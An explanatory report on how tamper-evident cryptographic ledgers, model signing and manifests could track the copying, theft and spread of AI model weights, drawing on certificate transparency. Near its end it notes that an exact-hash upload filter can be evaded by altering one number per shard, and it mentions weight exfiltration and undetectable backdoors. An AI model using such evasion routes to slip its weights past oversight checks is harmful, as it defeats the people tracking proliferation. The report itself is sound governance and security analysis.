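# Cryptographic ledgers for tracking the copying and spread of AI models

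## How AI models are copied, and what it would mean to keep track

A ledger of AI model copies would be a shared record of who copied a powerful model, who received it, what they made from it and which copies they later deleted. Cryptography would make the record tamper-evident, meaning readers could detect if anyone changed or removed an entry. Governments, or the parties to a treaty on AI, might use the ledger to follow proliferation, the spread of a model or its capabilities to more holders. No government or company appears to run one today, and nobody seems to have published a complete design.

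Much existing thinking about AI oversight focuses on computing power. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argued that monitoring computing power works only while powerful models need large, conspicuous data centres, and that small, hidden and freely downloadable models will increasingly escape it. Kembery's remedies concern access, security and scattered computing power. A ledger would address the same problem by tracking the models themselves.

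### What people copy, and how big it is

A trained AI model is a file, or a set of files, containing numbers called weights. A report from the research organisation RAND, quoted in SecurityWeek, describes weights as "just a very, very long series of numbers". To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Training means adjusting the weights until the answers come out well.

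Someone who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. RAND (2024) lists two other requirements, computing power and the architecture, which is the layout that determines how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a skilled person might infer the architecture from the weights. By contrast, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models and prices are old, but the weights file matters so much because running a model costs far less than making one. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, guessed that he spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file".

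The size is easy to work out. Take a model with one trillion weights, or parameters, and suppose that each takes up two bytes, which is a common format:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on one large drive or a few ordinary ones. Models of this size are already public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported one such release in October.

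Model files are often smaller than this calculation suggests, because developers store the numbers at lower precision. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. Its successor, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is roughly four and a half bits, or just over half a byte, per parameter. The parameter count grew 2.8 times, while the file grew only 1.6 times. RAND had assumed that leading models would keep growing and that their size would make unauthorised copying easier to notice. Two models from one company don't refute that, but they show that a model's parameter count can grow much faster than its file size.

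Copying a model's file leaves the original unchanged and still on the server, so nothing in the model shows that it was copied. If the server logs who reads the file, any evidence of the copying is in that log.

### Routine copies and routes of spread

Most copying is routine. During training, developers save checkpoints (versions of the weights at one moment) so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash and so that researchers can compare stages. They back up these checkpoints on other machines. Once a model is in service, no single machine could answer all its users, so the company loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, often in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud partners. A large developer can therefore create and delete copies all day without the model spreading to anyone else.

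Spread begins when the weights, or the abilities they carry, reach someone new. The main routes are these:

- A developer licenses the model to a customer that runs it on its own machines. OpenAI did this with its o3 model at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.
- A developer publishes the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download it and run it on their own machines, as Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, reported of that release.
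- Someone who has legitimate access leaks the weights. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked for good; it pointed to models from Meta and the French company Mistral.
- An outsider steals them. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to rank work on AI security by importance, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Tamper-resistant hardware to hold the weights, which engineers have yet to develop, came eighth.
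- A holder alters the model and passes on the result, a derivative. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, for instance, is an outside developer's version of K3 at much lower precision.
- Someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. This is distillation, and it passes on capabilities without anybody copying a weight.

Nobody can reverse the open release of a model. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe open-weight models circulating on sites ranging from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, to dark web forums.

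This also limits what tracking closed models could achieve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. If that gap persists, even a perfect record of every copy of a closed model would show who had its capabilities for only the few months before a comparable model became free to download. Those months might still matter a lot, for example if the model were unusually good at breaking into computers and defenders needed the time to repair their software.

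Know-how also spreads, and a ledger of files cannot list it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques behind a model, unlike its weights, don't exist as a single digital object. They are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal some of them.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

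A ledger can't hold two-terabyte files, and developers wouldn't hand them over anyway, so it needs a short name for each one. The name can come from a hash function, which is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the H changes one bit in the computer's memory, and the code then begins 185f8db3. The same function works on a file of weights, which has trillions more bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 code, or to reconstruct a file of weights from its code.

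Now suppose a laboratory sends a checkpoint to a partner company. The laboratory writes a statement saying that the file with this hash went to this partner on 3 March, and adds a digital signature to show that the statement comes from the laboratory. The laboratory holds a pair of matching keys, one secret and one public. Only the secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. The partner signs a receipt the same way. Unless someone has stolen a key, neither side can later deny having made its statement.

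The laboratory and its partner may not want every reader to see the partner's name. To hide it, the laboratory joins the name to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes only the result, which is called a commitment. If it hashed the name alone, a reader could hash the names of all the likely partners and see which one matched. The laboratory can't swap in a different name later, and readers learn nothing about the name until the laboratory reveals it along with the number. Anyone can then redo the hash and check that it matches.

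The statement could still be false or incomplete. The laboratory could hash one file and send another, or send a second copy elsewhere without recording it. Even a correct hash only identifies the model, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, points out that knowing which model one is dealing with is not enough reason to trust it.

### Four different questions

"Keeping track" of a model could mean answering any of four questions:

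1. Does this model exist?
2. Where are its copies?
3. Who holds them?
4. What have people made from them?

In January 2025, Axios reported in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers from other national laboratories could use it. According to Keating's Vox report *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which van der Weij excerpted on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the laboratory that May in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that Venado, by then on a classified network, was running o3.

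The first question is easy to answer in this case, since OpenAI sold access to o3 publicly. The answer to the second includes more than Venado, because the briefcases also held a copy, and a ledger would need an entry for what became of it. The third requires a rule for what counts as holding a model, since OpenAI made o3, a government laboratory has it on its machine, and scientists elsewhere may use it without having a copy. If the laboratory trained its copy further on its own data, the result would be a new file with a new hash. That hash would not show that the file came from o3, so answering the fourth question would depend on the laboratory reporting what it had done.

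With an open release, the first question is again trivial to answer and the other three are nearly impossible. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. The number of holders could be lower or higher, because one machine may download the same file many times and one person may pass it on to hundreds of others. Researchers who study open models mostly start with a model found in the wild and ask, in the words of Casper and colleagues, "What model is this?" A ledger works in the opposite direction, recording every copy from the source outward, which is feasible only while there are few enough holders to track.

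### Where the idea comes from

One strand of the idea is the call for national registries of AI models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that the public could not know who was building more powerful models, or "to whom those models may be made available". Their proposed registry mainly addressed who was building them. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training and known capabilities to a government office, but would not hand over the weights. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, developed this into a full proposal, with entries for training compute, security measures and whether the model is open-source, which developers would confirm or update twice a year. The entries do not include an inventory of copies, although the paper describes a US programme for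 dangerous biological agents in which each registered organisation must disclose what it handles and who has access to it. The European Union's AI register also lists systems rather than copies. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it records that a system exists and who provides it.

A second strand comes from people who want to verify agreements about how developers train AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal, which it traces to Shavit's 2023 work, for chips that occasionally save a snapshot or a hash of the weights in their memory, ideally signed by the chip. It rates this as one to five years away. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes a "Merkle Weight Chain" for models that keep changing in use. Each new hash covers the current weights and the previous hash, so rewriting an old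 state would break every later link, and one outside verifier checks the chain. Both ideas concern a model's history, and the chain would look the same if someone copied the model halfway through.

The third strand, certificate transparency, is already in use. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and certificate transparency records each certificate issued in public logs that accept new entries but don't allow unnoticed changes to old ones. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A ledger of model copies would use the same kind of log, but it would be harder to enforce, because a browser can refuse a certificate that isn't in the logs, while a computer will normally run a copied model whether or not anyone has recorded it.

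An appendix to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) may be the closest anyone has come in print to combining these strands. It briefly sketches a "model ledger" that holds a hash of each checkpoint. A government that wanted to start today would find hashes, signatures and public logs ready to use, some early registers that list systems, and proposals for chips that log weights, but no shared record of where the copies of any closed model are.

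## How a tamper-evident log works

The operator of a ledger kept in an ordinary database could change or delete an entry without anyone outside noticing. Signatures on the entries stop the operator from inventing a laboratory's statement, but not from deleting one. A tamper-evident log makes deletions detectable by linking all the entries together. Engineers have run such logs on a large scale for more than a decade, mostly for website certificates.

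Suppose a small ledger holds eight entries, each with its submitter's signature:

1. A laboratory registers a new model by its hash.
2. The laboratory copies the model to a backup server.
3. The laboratory sends a copy to a partner company.
4. The partner signs a receipt.
5. The partner trains its copy further and registers the result.
6. The partner copies the new version to a second data centre.
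7. The laboratory deletes its backup.
8. A government agency receives a copy of the original model.

### From a chain to a tree

The simplest way to link the entries is a hash chain. The operator hashes entry 1, hashes the result together with entry 2, hashes that result together with entry 3, and so on. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and every earlier one. If the operator later edits entry 3 to name a different partner, the third hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

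The operator could recompute the whole chain after the edit, and the new chain would look valid. The edit is detectable only if someone else has kept the old eighth hash. The Merkle Weight Chain in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* also depends on an outside verifier holding the latest hash.

Checking a single entry against a chain is slow, though. To confirm that entry 3 belongs, a reader needs the hash before it and the hash of every later entry. In a log of a billion entries, that is nearly a billion hashes, or about 32 gigabytes at 32 bytes each.

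Most modern logs instead use a Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. In the diagram, H3 is the hash of entry 3, and H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined together.

```
                     root
                /            \
           H1234              H5678
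          /     \            /     \
       H12       H34      H56       H78
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
    H1    H2  H3    H4  H5    H6  H7    H8
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives exact rules for building such a tree. The log puts a byte with the value 0 in front of an entry before hashing it, and a byte with the value 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The number of entries doesn't have to be a power of two. With seven entries, H7 would take the place of H78.

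The operator then signs a short statement containing the root, the number of entries and the time. A reader who keeps this signed root can check everything else against it.

### Two kinds of proof

Say an inspector has a copy of entry 3 and the signed root, and wants to know whether the entry is really in the log. The operator sends three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The inspector then does four calculations:

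- Hash entry 3 to get H3.
- Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
- Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
- Hash H1234 with H5678 to get the root.

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. To fake one, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible. The inspector doesn't see the other seven entries, but could use H4 to test guesses about entry 4 unless that entry contains a random number, as a commitment does.

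A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of a log. Suppose the inspector saved the signed root when the log had six entries. That old root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends H1234, H56 and H78. The inspector hashes H1234 with H56, which should give the old root. The inspector then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678, which should give the new root. Both calculations use the same H1234 and H56, so the first six entries must be the same in both versions. If the operator had deleted entry 2, it could not supply hashes that produce both roots.

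An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. Eight entries need three hashes because 8 = 2³. A log of about a billion entries needs 30, because 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824:

30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes.

A consistency proof for the same log takes at most one more hash. A ledger that received a million entries a day would take almost three years to reach this size. Some certificate logs are already larger. In April, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) published a signed root for a log of 3,061,461,920 entries. An inclusion proof for that log takes at most 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

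Neither proof shows whether an entry is still current. The cryptography engineer Valsorda points out in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that an inclusion proof guarantees that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one on its subject. The proof for entry 2, the backup copy, stays valid after the laboratory deletes the backup in entry 7. To find out which copies exist now, someone has to read the whole log. That would be manageable for a ledger of closely held models. Valsorda and others are working on an index that readers could verify without downloading everything.

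### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. If the government behind the agency in entry 8 wanted to hide its copy from a treaty partner, the operator could show that government the true log and show the partner a log in which entry 8 records something harmless. Both logs would be properly built, so every inclusion and consistency proof would pass for both readers. Laurie and colleagues concede that their proofs cannot rule out a split view and that readers therefore have to trust the operator.

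The deception is hard to keep up because once two logs differ in one entry, all their later roots differ too. The operator must remember which version each reader has seen and keep showing them that version. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard for logs of the keys that people use in encrypted messaging, describes such a fork as permanent and easy to detect. But two readers have to compare their roots to detect it, and rival governments may not do so often.

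Independent parties called witnesses can do the comparing and countersign a log's roots. Before signing a new root, a witness checks a proof that it is consistent with the last one it signed. The witness only has to store that last root for each log, so it takes few resources to run. An honest witness that has signed the true log, with the agency's copy in it, will not sign the false one. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. Valsorda's log, a small public directory of encryption keys, requires signatures from two of three witnesses, and collecting them adds less than a second.

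How much protection witnesses give depends on how many must sign. If two out of three must sign, any two pairs share at least one witness, so an operator needs one dishonest witness to get signatures on two conflicting roots. If four out of five must sign, any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so the operator needs three dishonest ones. If only three out of ten must sign, the operator needs none, because it could show one log to three honest witnesses and a different log to three others. For that case, Valsorda recommends giving the people who monitor the log signatures from at least eight of the ten, since any eight and any three must overlap. For two treaty partners, one witness each would be enough, provided both partners rejected any root without both signatures.

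Witnesses don't read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from a site for developers of these logs, gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices. A witness can confirm that the log only grows, but not that the firmware in it is legitimate. Monitors check the contents by reading each new entry and looking for anything wrong, and Valsorda considers a log useless without monitors.

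Witness networks are still small. Trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, according to the same Transparency.dev post. Transparency.dev also reports that Google's team was running test witnesses in 2026 and still preparing one for production.

### What happened with website certificates

Certificate Transparency is the best evidence for how such logs behave in practice. Companies called certificate authorities issue website certificates. Browsers trusted dozens of these authorities, any of them could issue a certificate for any site, and the site's owner might never find out. In 2011, after a break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar, investigators found over 500 fake certificates. Attackers had used them to intercept traffic from Iran, according to Transparency.dev's history of the project.

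Google launched the first log in March 2013, and the certificate authority DigiCert launched the first outside Google that September. According to DigiCert, Google required authorities to log one premium type of certificate from 2015 and the other types from April 2018. Aas (2025) notes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013.

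An authority submits a new certificate to several logs. Each log replies with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, and the authority attaches these timestamps to the certificate. Chrome requires timestamps from two logs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days, and at least two organisations must run those logs. If a site's certificate arrives with no timestamps, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning, as Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* explains. Firefox and Edge use Chrome's list of accepted logs, while Apple keeps its own, according to agwa.name, the site of Andrew Ayer, who runs a log-monitoring service.

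Chrome checks the timestamps in which logs promise to add a certificate, but it doesn't check inclusion proofs, which would show that the logs had added it. Two log operators could therefore collude, issue timestamps for a fake certificate and never add it to their logs. The remedy, according to the web security company Hardenize, is to collect the timestamps that browsers encounter and check whether the logs contain the matching certificates.

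The logs have failed fairly often. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log:

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
| The log promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates later than promised | 5 | 0 |
| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
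| The log signed inconsistent roots | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry was inconsistent | 1 | 1 |
| The log's secret signing key leaked | 1 | 1 |

Ayer does not attribute any of these failures to cheating by an operator. The causes include overloaded databases, configuration mistakes and, in two cases, cosmic rays. Many of the failures occurred because logs issued a promise to include a certificate before adding it. Ayer recommends that a log issue no promise until it has signed and stored a root that includes the entry. A ledger of model copies could adopt this rule from the start, because the receipt for a two-terabyte transfer does not have to arrive within milliseconds.

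A post on Ayer's site, agwa.name, explains how one flipped bit, a 0 or 1 that changed by accident, ended a DigiCert log called Yeti 2022. DigiCert had already signed a root that included the damaged data, so it couldn't correct the data without contradicting that root. This is the same constraint that prevents an operator from rewriting past entries. DigiCert also couldn't find a valid certificate to match the damaged hash.

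Web users hardly notice these failures, because each certificate relies on more than one log. When someone compromised DigiCert's CT2 log in May 2020, DigiCert (2020) stopped adding to it and told customers that their existing certificates should keep working. Chrome's *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* explains that Chrome treats accidents as equivalent to deliberate misbehaviour and retires the log. Rival governments would find that harder, because a database fault that looks exactly like tampering could start a dispute between them. A treaty ledger would need at least two independently run logs, so that the parties could drop a broken one without losing the record.

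Certificate Transparency works mainly because browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Laurie and colleagues expected this to be certificate authorities' main reason to log certificates. It also exposes attackers, because a fake certificate must be logged before browsers will accept it, and the site's real owner can then see it in the log. Valsorda describes a similar check in the programming language Go, whose download tool verifies an inclusion proof for every software package before accepting it.

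A stolen model can run without a ledger entry, so a ledger of models would need a way to block unlogged ones, such as chips that won't load their weights or cloud companies that won't host them. Even Chrome, which rejects website certificates that haven't been logged, stops enforcing that rule after 70 days without a fresh list of logs, so that an outdated list doesn't block valid sites.

### Does a ledger need a blockchain?

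A ledger can have more than one operator. Known parties, such as the members of a treaty, could each keep a full copy and vote on every addition. Or the ledger could use a public blockchain, where anyone can keep a copy and strangers follow the software's rules to agree on the next batch of entries.

| | One operator with witnesses | Ledger shared among known parties | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
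| Whom readers must trust | Enough witnesses not to help the operator cheat, and the operator to accept entries | In common designs, more than two thirds of the parties | Whoever holds most of the network's computing power or staked money |
| Cost | One server and some storage, plus very cheap witnesses | A server and staff for each party | A fee for each entry |
| Speed | About a second | Usually seconds | From seconds to an hour, depending on the blockchain |
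| Privacy | The operator sees the entries and can limit who else does | All parties see the entries unless submitters hide the contents | Anyone can see the entries unless submitters hide the contents |

A log run by a single operator costs less than it used to. Aas reported that Let's Encrypt was paying almost a million dollars a year in cloud costs for its older logs, which kept 7 to 10 terabytes of data in each database. The organisation planned to shut them down in February 2026 and move entirely to a newer design that stores the log as plain files. One newer log, Tuscolo, costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to the publisher Feisty Duck. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, a paper on some of this newer software by its developers, reports that the software was designed for 30 times the rate at which the whole web issues certificates and was using about 40%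 of one processor core. A ledger of closed models would be a light load by comparison.

Sharing the ledger among known parties mainly protects them against an operator who refuses entries or disappears. With the usual voting schemes, a ledger shared by ten treaty members could keep working even if three of them broke down or cheated. This might be worth the extra cost if no single operator were acceptable to all sides. A public blockchain gives stronger protection, because no small group can easily keep an entry out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that Bitcoin has had no major outage in well over a decade, though other blockchains have failed repeatedly. The survey also notes that blockchains have no built-in confidentiality, which is a drawback for a ledger listing where a country keeps its most valuable models.

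Submitters can hide the contents in any of the three designs. Valsorda's directory replaces each email address with a code that anyone can verify but only the operator can compute, using a secret key. This prevents outsiders from testing guesses at an address by hashing them. A ledger could do the same with the names of laboratories and data centres. It could also keep its entries private and post only its signed root to a public blockchain, perhaps once a day. All readers would then see the same root, and the operator would pay for one short entry a day.

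A log with witnesses therefore looks sufficient for most purposes, because a ledger of models doesn't have the problem that blockchains solve. A bitcoin exists only as entries in the Bitcoin ledger, so whoever changes the ledger moves the money, but a model is a file stored outside the ledger, and changing its entry doesn't move the file.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists as a common misconception the idea that recording a model's history on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. A developer can record that it trained a model on certain data, but the record doesn't prove that it did. Even someone who knew exactly which data the developer used couldn't predict the model's behaviour, which also depends on the training procedure and the hardware. Training normally involves some randomness, so an inspector can't repeat it and expect to get the same weights. There is also no generally effective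 way to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even with access to the weights.

The survey does identify a use for publishing the hashes of open-weight models, which is to let people who download a model check that it is authentic. An ordinary log could also do this. A ledger of copies has an easier task than the one the survey criticises, because it only needs to show where a model is, not whether it is safe. But a blockchain would preserve a false statement about where a copy is just as well as a true one. The survey gives the example of cameras that sign photographs to show their origin. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture displayed on a good screen, the camera will still add a valid signature.

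### Tamper evidence and completeness

These proofs cover only entries that someone submitted. If the laboratory in the example makes another copy of its model and tells nobody, the log still has eight entries, the inclusion and consistency proofs still pass, and honest witnesses still sign the root. Tamper evidence doesn't provide completeness, the property that every event that should be in the log is in it.

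Some omissions leave evidence. If an operator signs a promise to add an entry and then fails to add it, the submitter can show the promise and demand an inclusion proof, which the operator can't produce. This only helps if someone submitted the entry.

The second half of *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* considers owners who don't want to comply. If a company has to stop using a model for a review whenever it reports a significant change, it has a reason to make changes without reporting them. The paper treats an unusually long gap in such a company's reports as a warning sign, and concludes that continuous reporting can reduce the need for intrusive audits but never replace them. A laboratory that needed a licence to send a model abroad would have the same incentive to avoid reporting.

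Tamper evidence becomes useful again if inspectors find the hidden copy, say on a server a year later. The laboratory can't add a backdated entry unnoticed, because witnesses signed the roots from that period and readers kept them. It can add a new entry, but that entry will come after a year of signed roots that don't include it, so the inspectors can prove that the laboratory recorded the copy only after they found it.

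## Identifying a model by its exact contents

Inspectors who find an unrecorded copy on a server have to show that it is a model the laboratory registered. If its files are identical to the registered ones, the matching hashes show this. But a large model consists of hundreds of files, and people change those files for ordinary reasons such as saving memory. The parties to a ledger would need to agree on what to hash, and to recognize that a mismatch is only weak evidence that the copy is a different model.

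### From hundreds of files to one code

Developers usually split a large model's weights into files called shards, which are easier to move and load than one huge file. A few small files go with them, including a configuration file, which describes the architecture, and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. Four steps give the whole collection one identity:

1. Hash each file.
2. List the hashes in a manifest, in a fixed order and layout.
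3. Hash the manifest. The result is the model's root hash.
4. Sign the manifest and record the signature in a log.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest for all of a model's files rather than signing each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine files from two versions of a model and every signature would still be valid.

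A 7.72-terabyte model might be split into 772 shards of ten gigabytes each. At 32 bytes per hash, the shard hashes in its manifest take up 772 × 32 = 24,704 bytes, and the root hash takes up 32. An inspector who finds a copy checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on the disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. If one shard differs, the inspector can see which one.

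Hashing is the slow part, because a computer has to read every byte. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, the whole model takes 7,720 seconds, or a little over two hours. Sixteen cores hashing different shards would take about eight minutes, provided the storage could supply 16 gigabytes per second. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file separately, which divides the work further. A machine that uses only some of the files can check just those.

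Two hours matters little when a laboratory registers a model once, but it matters more if every server repeats the check each time it restarts. CoSAI does recommend checking a model just before loading it into memory, in case someone altered it after the download.

The manifest also covers the small files, so if a developer corrects a typo in the configuration file, the root hash changes even though the weights are the same. A ledger could avoid this false alarm by giving the weights their own manifest.

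### Model signing today

Tools for these steps already exist. In April 2025 Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a library for signing models, as part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). They built it so that people who download open models can check that nobody has tampered with them. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) mentions that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could have let attackers upload malicious models under other people's names. An attacker with only such a token could replace a model but could not sign the replacement as its publisher.

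Google recommends using the library with Sigstore, a set of services that spares developers from guarding a secret key for years. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, a developer creates a new pair of keys and proves control of an existing online account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. The developer signs, and Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature's details. Publishers can watch Rekor for signatures they didn't make, much as website owners watch certificate logs.

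This ensures that every user gets the same model only if users can also be sure that they are all seeing the same log, which takes witnesses or some other way of comparing roots. Without that assurance, Google's claim that it makes split views impossible is too strong.

Few publishers signed their models before this library came out. Hugging Face offers an older scheme in which publishers sign each change to a repository with a key they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 showing that fewer than 2% of models used it. The Python Package Index, the main site for sharing Python software, dropped a similar option because few publishers used it and nobody could verify many of the signatures. Maven Central, a repository for Java software, only publishes signed packages. Sigstore makes signing somewhat more convenient, but a ledger would probably also need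 to require signatures, as Maven Central does.

Signing also doesn't record how a model spreads. All copies of a signed model have the same manifest and signature. The log gains one entry when the developer signs the model, and downloads add no further entries. To track copying, a ledger would need a separate signed statement and receipt for each transfer.

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that it came from a certain process and inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. A ledger would use the first kind to identify models and the second to link derivatives to their originals. If a signer turns out to have lied, CoSAI says readers can trust that signer less in future. This works for a company choosing among suppliers, but it is less help to a government that learns too late that a treaty partner misreported a dangerous model.

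CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. Early signing would also help a ledger, because thieves can steal a checkpoint months before release. If the laboratory registers only finished models, there will be no hash to compare with the stolen checkpoint.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* may be the most developed format for derivatives. It adapts a standard best known for recording the origins of photographs and videos. A signed manifest accompanies the model and lists its "ingredients". A fine-tuned model's ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning data, and a checkpoint's are the previous checkpoint and the training data. If the model has many files, one top-level manifest can point to all of them and give their hashes. Readers can follow the ingredient links back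 from any release to an ancestor it shares with others.

Many people customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only together with the base model. The adapter changes how the model behaves but leaves the base model's files, and so its hash, unchanged. C2PA lets people describe the combination either as a fine-tuned model or as an ensemble of two models, but doesn't yet explain how to represent ensembles. This gap would matter to a ledger because two companies could record the same arrangement in different ways. C2PA's guidance is also loose about hash functions, and one of its examples names SHA-1. A ledger would have to rule out this older function because researchers have found pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

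Like the other signing schemes, C2PA relies on whoever makes a derivative to declare it. The manifest is usually a separate file, and deleting it doesn't affect how the model runs.

### Why a small change breaks the match

A file's hash depends on how its numbers are stored as well as on their values. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, the number 1 is stored as 3F80 (in hexadecimal, a compact way of writing bits). In FP16, another 16-bit format, it is stored as 3C00. Converting a file of ones from BF16 to FP16 would leave every value the same but change the hash completely.

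Some of these mismatches are avoidable, and others are not:

| Change | Effect on the weights | How the parties could still get a match |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the model into different shards | None | Hash the weights in a fixed order, ignoring where files begin and end |
| Converting to another file format | None, if the new format holds the same values | Put the weights into a standard format before hashing |
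| Lowering the precision | Most change slightly | Repeat the conversion on the original, with the same software and settings |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all change | Usually impossible, since repeated training rarely gives identical weights |
| Deliberately altering one weight | One changes | Impossible without knowing which weight changed, and how |

Lowering the precision is the most common change that alters the weights' values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format stores each weight in four bits. Each four-bit value can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative, and is multiplied by a scaling factor shared by a block of 16 weights. If the scaling factor is 0.01, weights of 0.0287 and 0.0312 both become 0.03. An inspector who has only the four-bit copy can't tell which of the two the original weight was, and so can't rebuild the original file and hash it.

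A new hash does not show how much a change matters. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, or around 128,000 of some 800 million numbers. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Adding a meaningless amount to one weight would have changed the hash just as thoroughly.

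Exact hashes can still catch careless copying. A site such as Hugging Face could compare the hash of every uploaded file with a confidential list from the laboratories and hold back any that matched. This would stop an employee from releasing an unmodified checkpoint by mistake or in a hurry. Anyone who knew about the check could evade it with a few lines of code that change one number in each shard.

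### Models that keep changing

Some models continue to learn while people are using them, so each update produces a new file and a new hash. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* gives an exact formula for the Merkle Weight Chain that links these versions:

```
h_0 = Hash(W_0)
h_t = Hash(W_t, h_(t-1), Hash(B_t))
```

The first line hashes the original weights, W_0. The second applies to each update after that, where t is the number of the update. It combines three things before hashing them:

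- W_t, the weights after the update, which ties the new code to one exact version of the model.
- h_(t-1), the previous code in the chain, which fixes the order of the versions and everything that came before.
- Hash(B_t), a hash of the batch of data that the model learned from in this update.

The company can keep the batch private and hand over only its hash, which stops it from substituting a less incriminating batch if an investigator later demands the data. But the hash, like any logged claim about training data, doesn't prove that the company trained on that batch.

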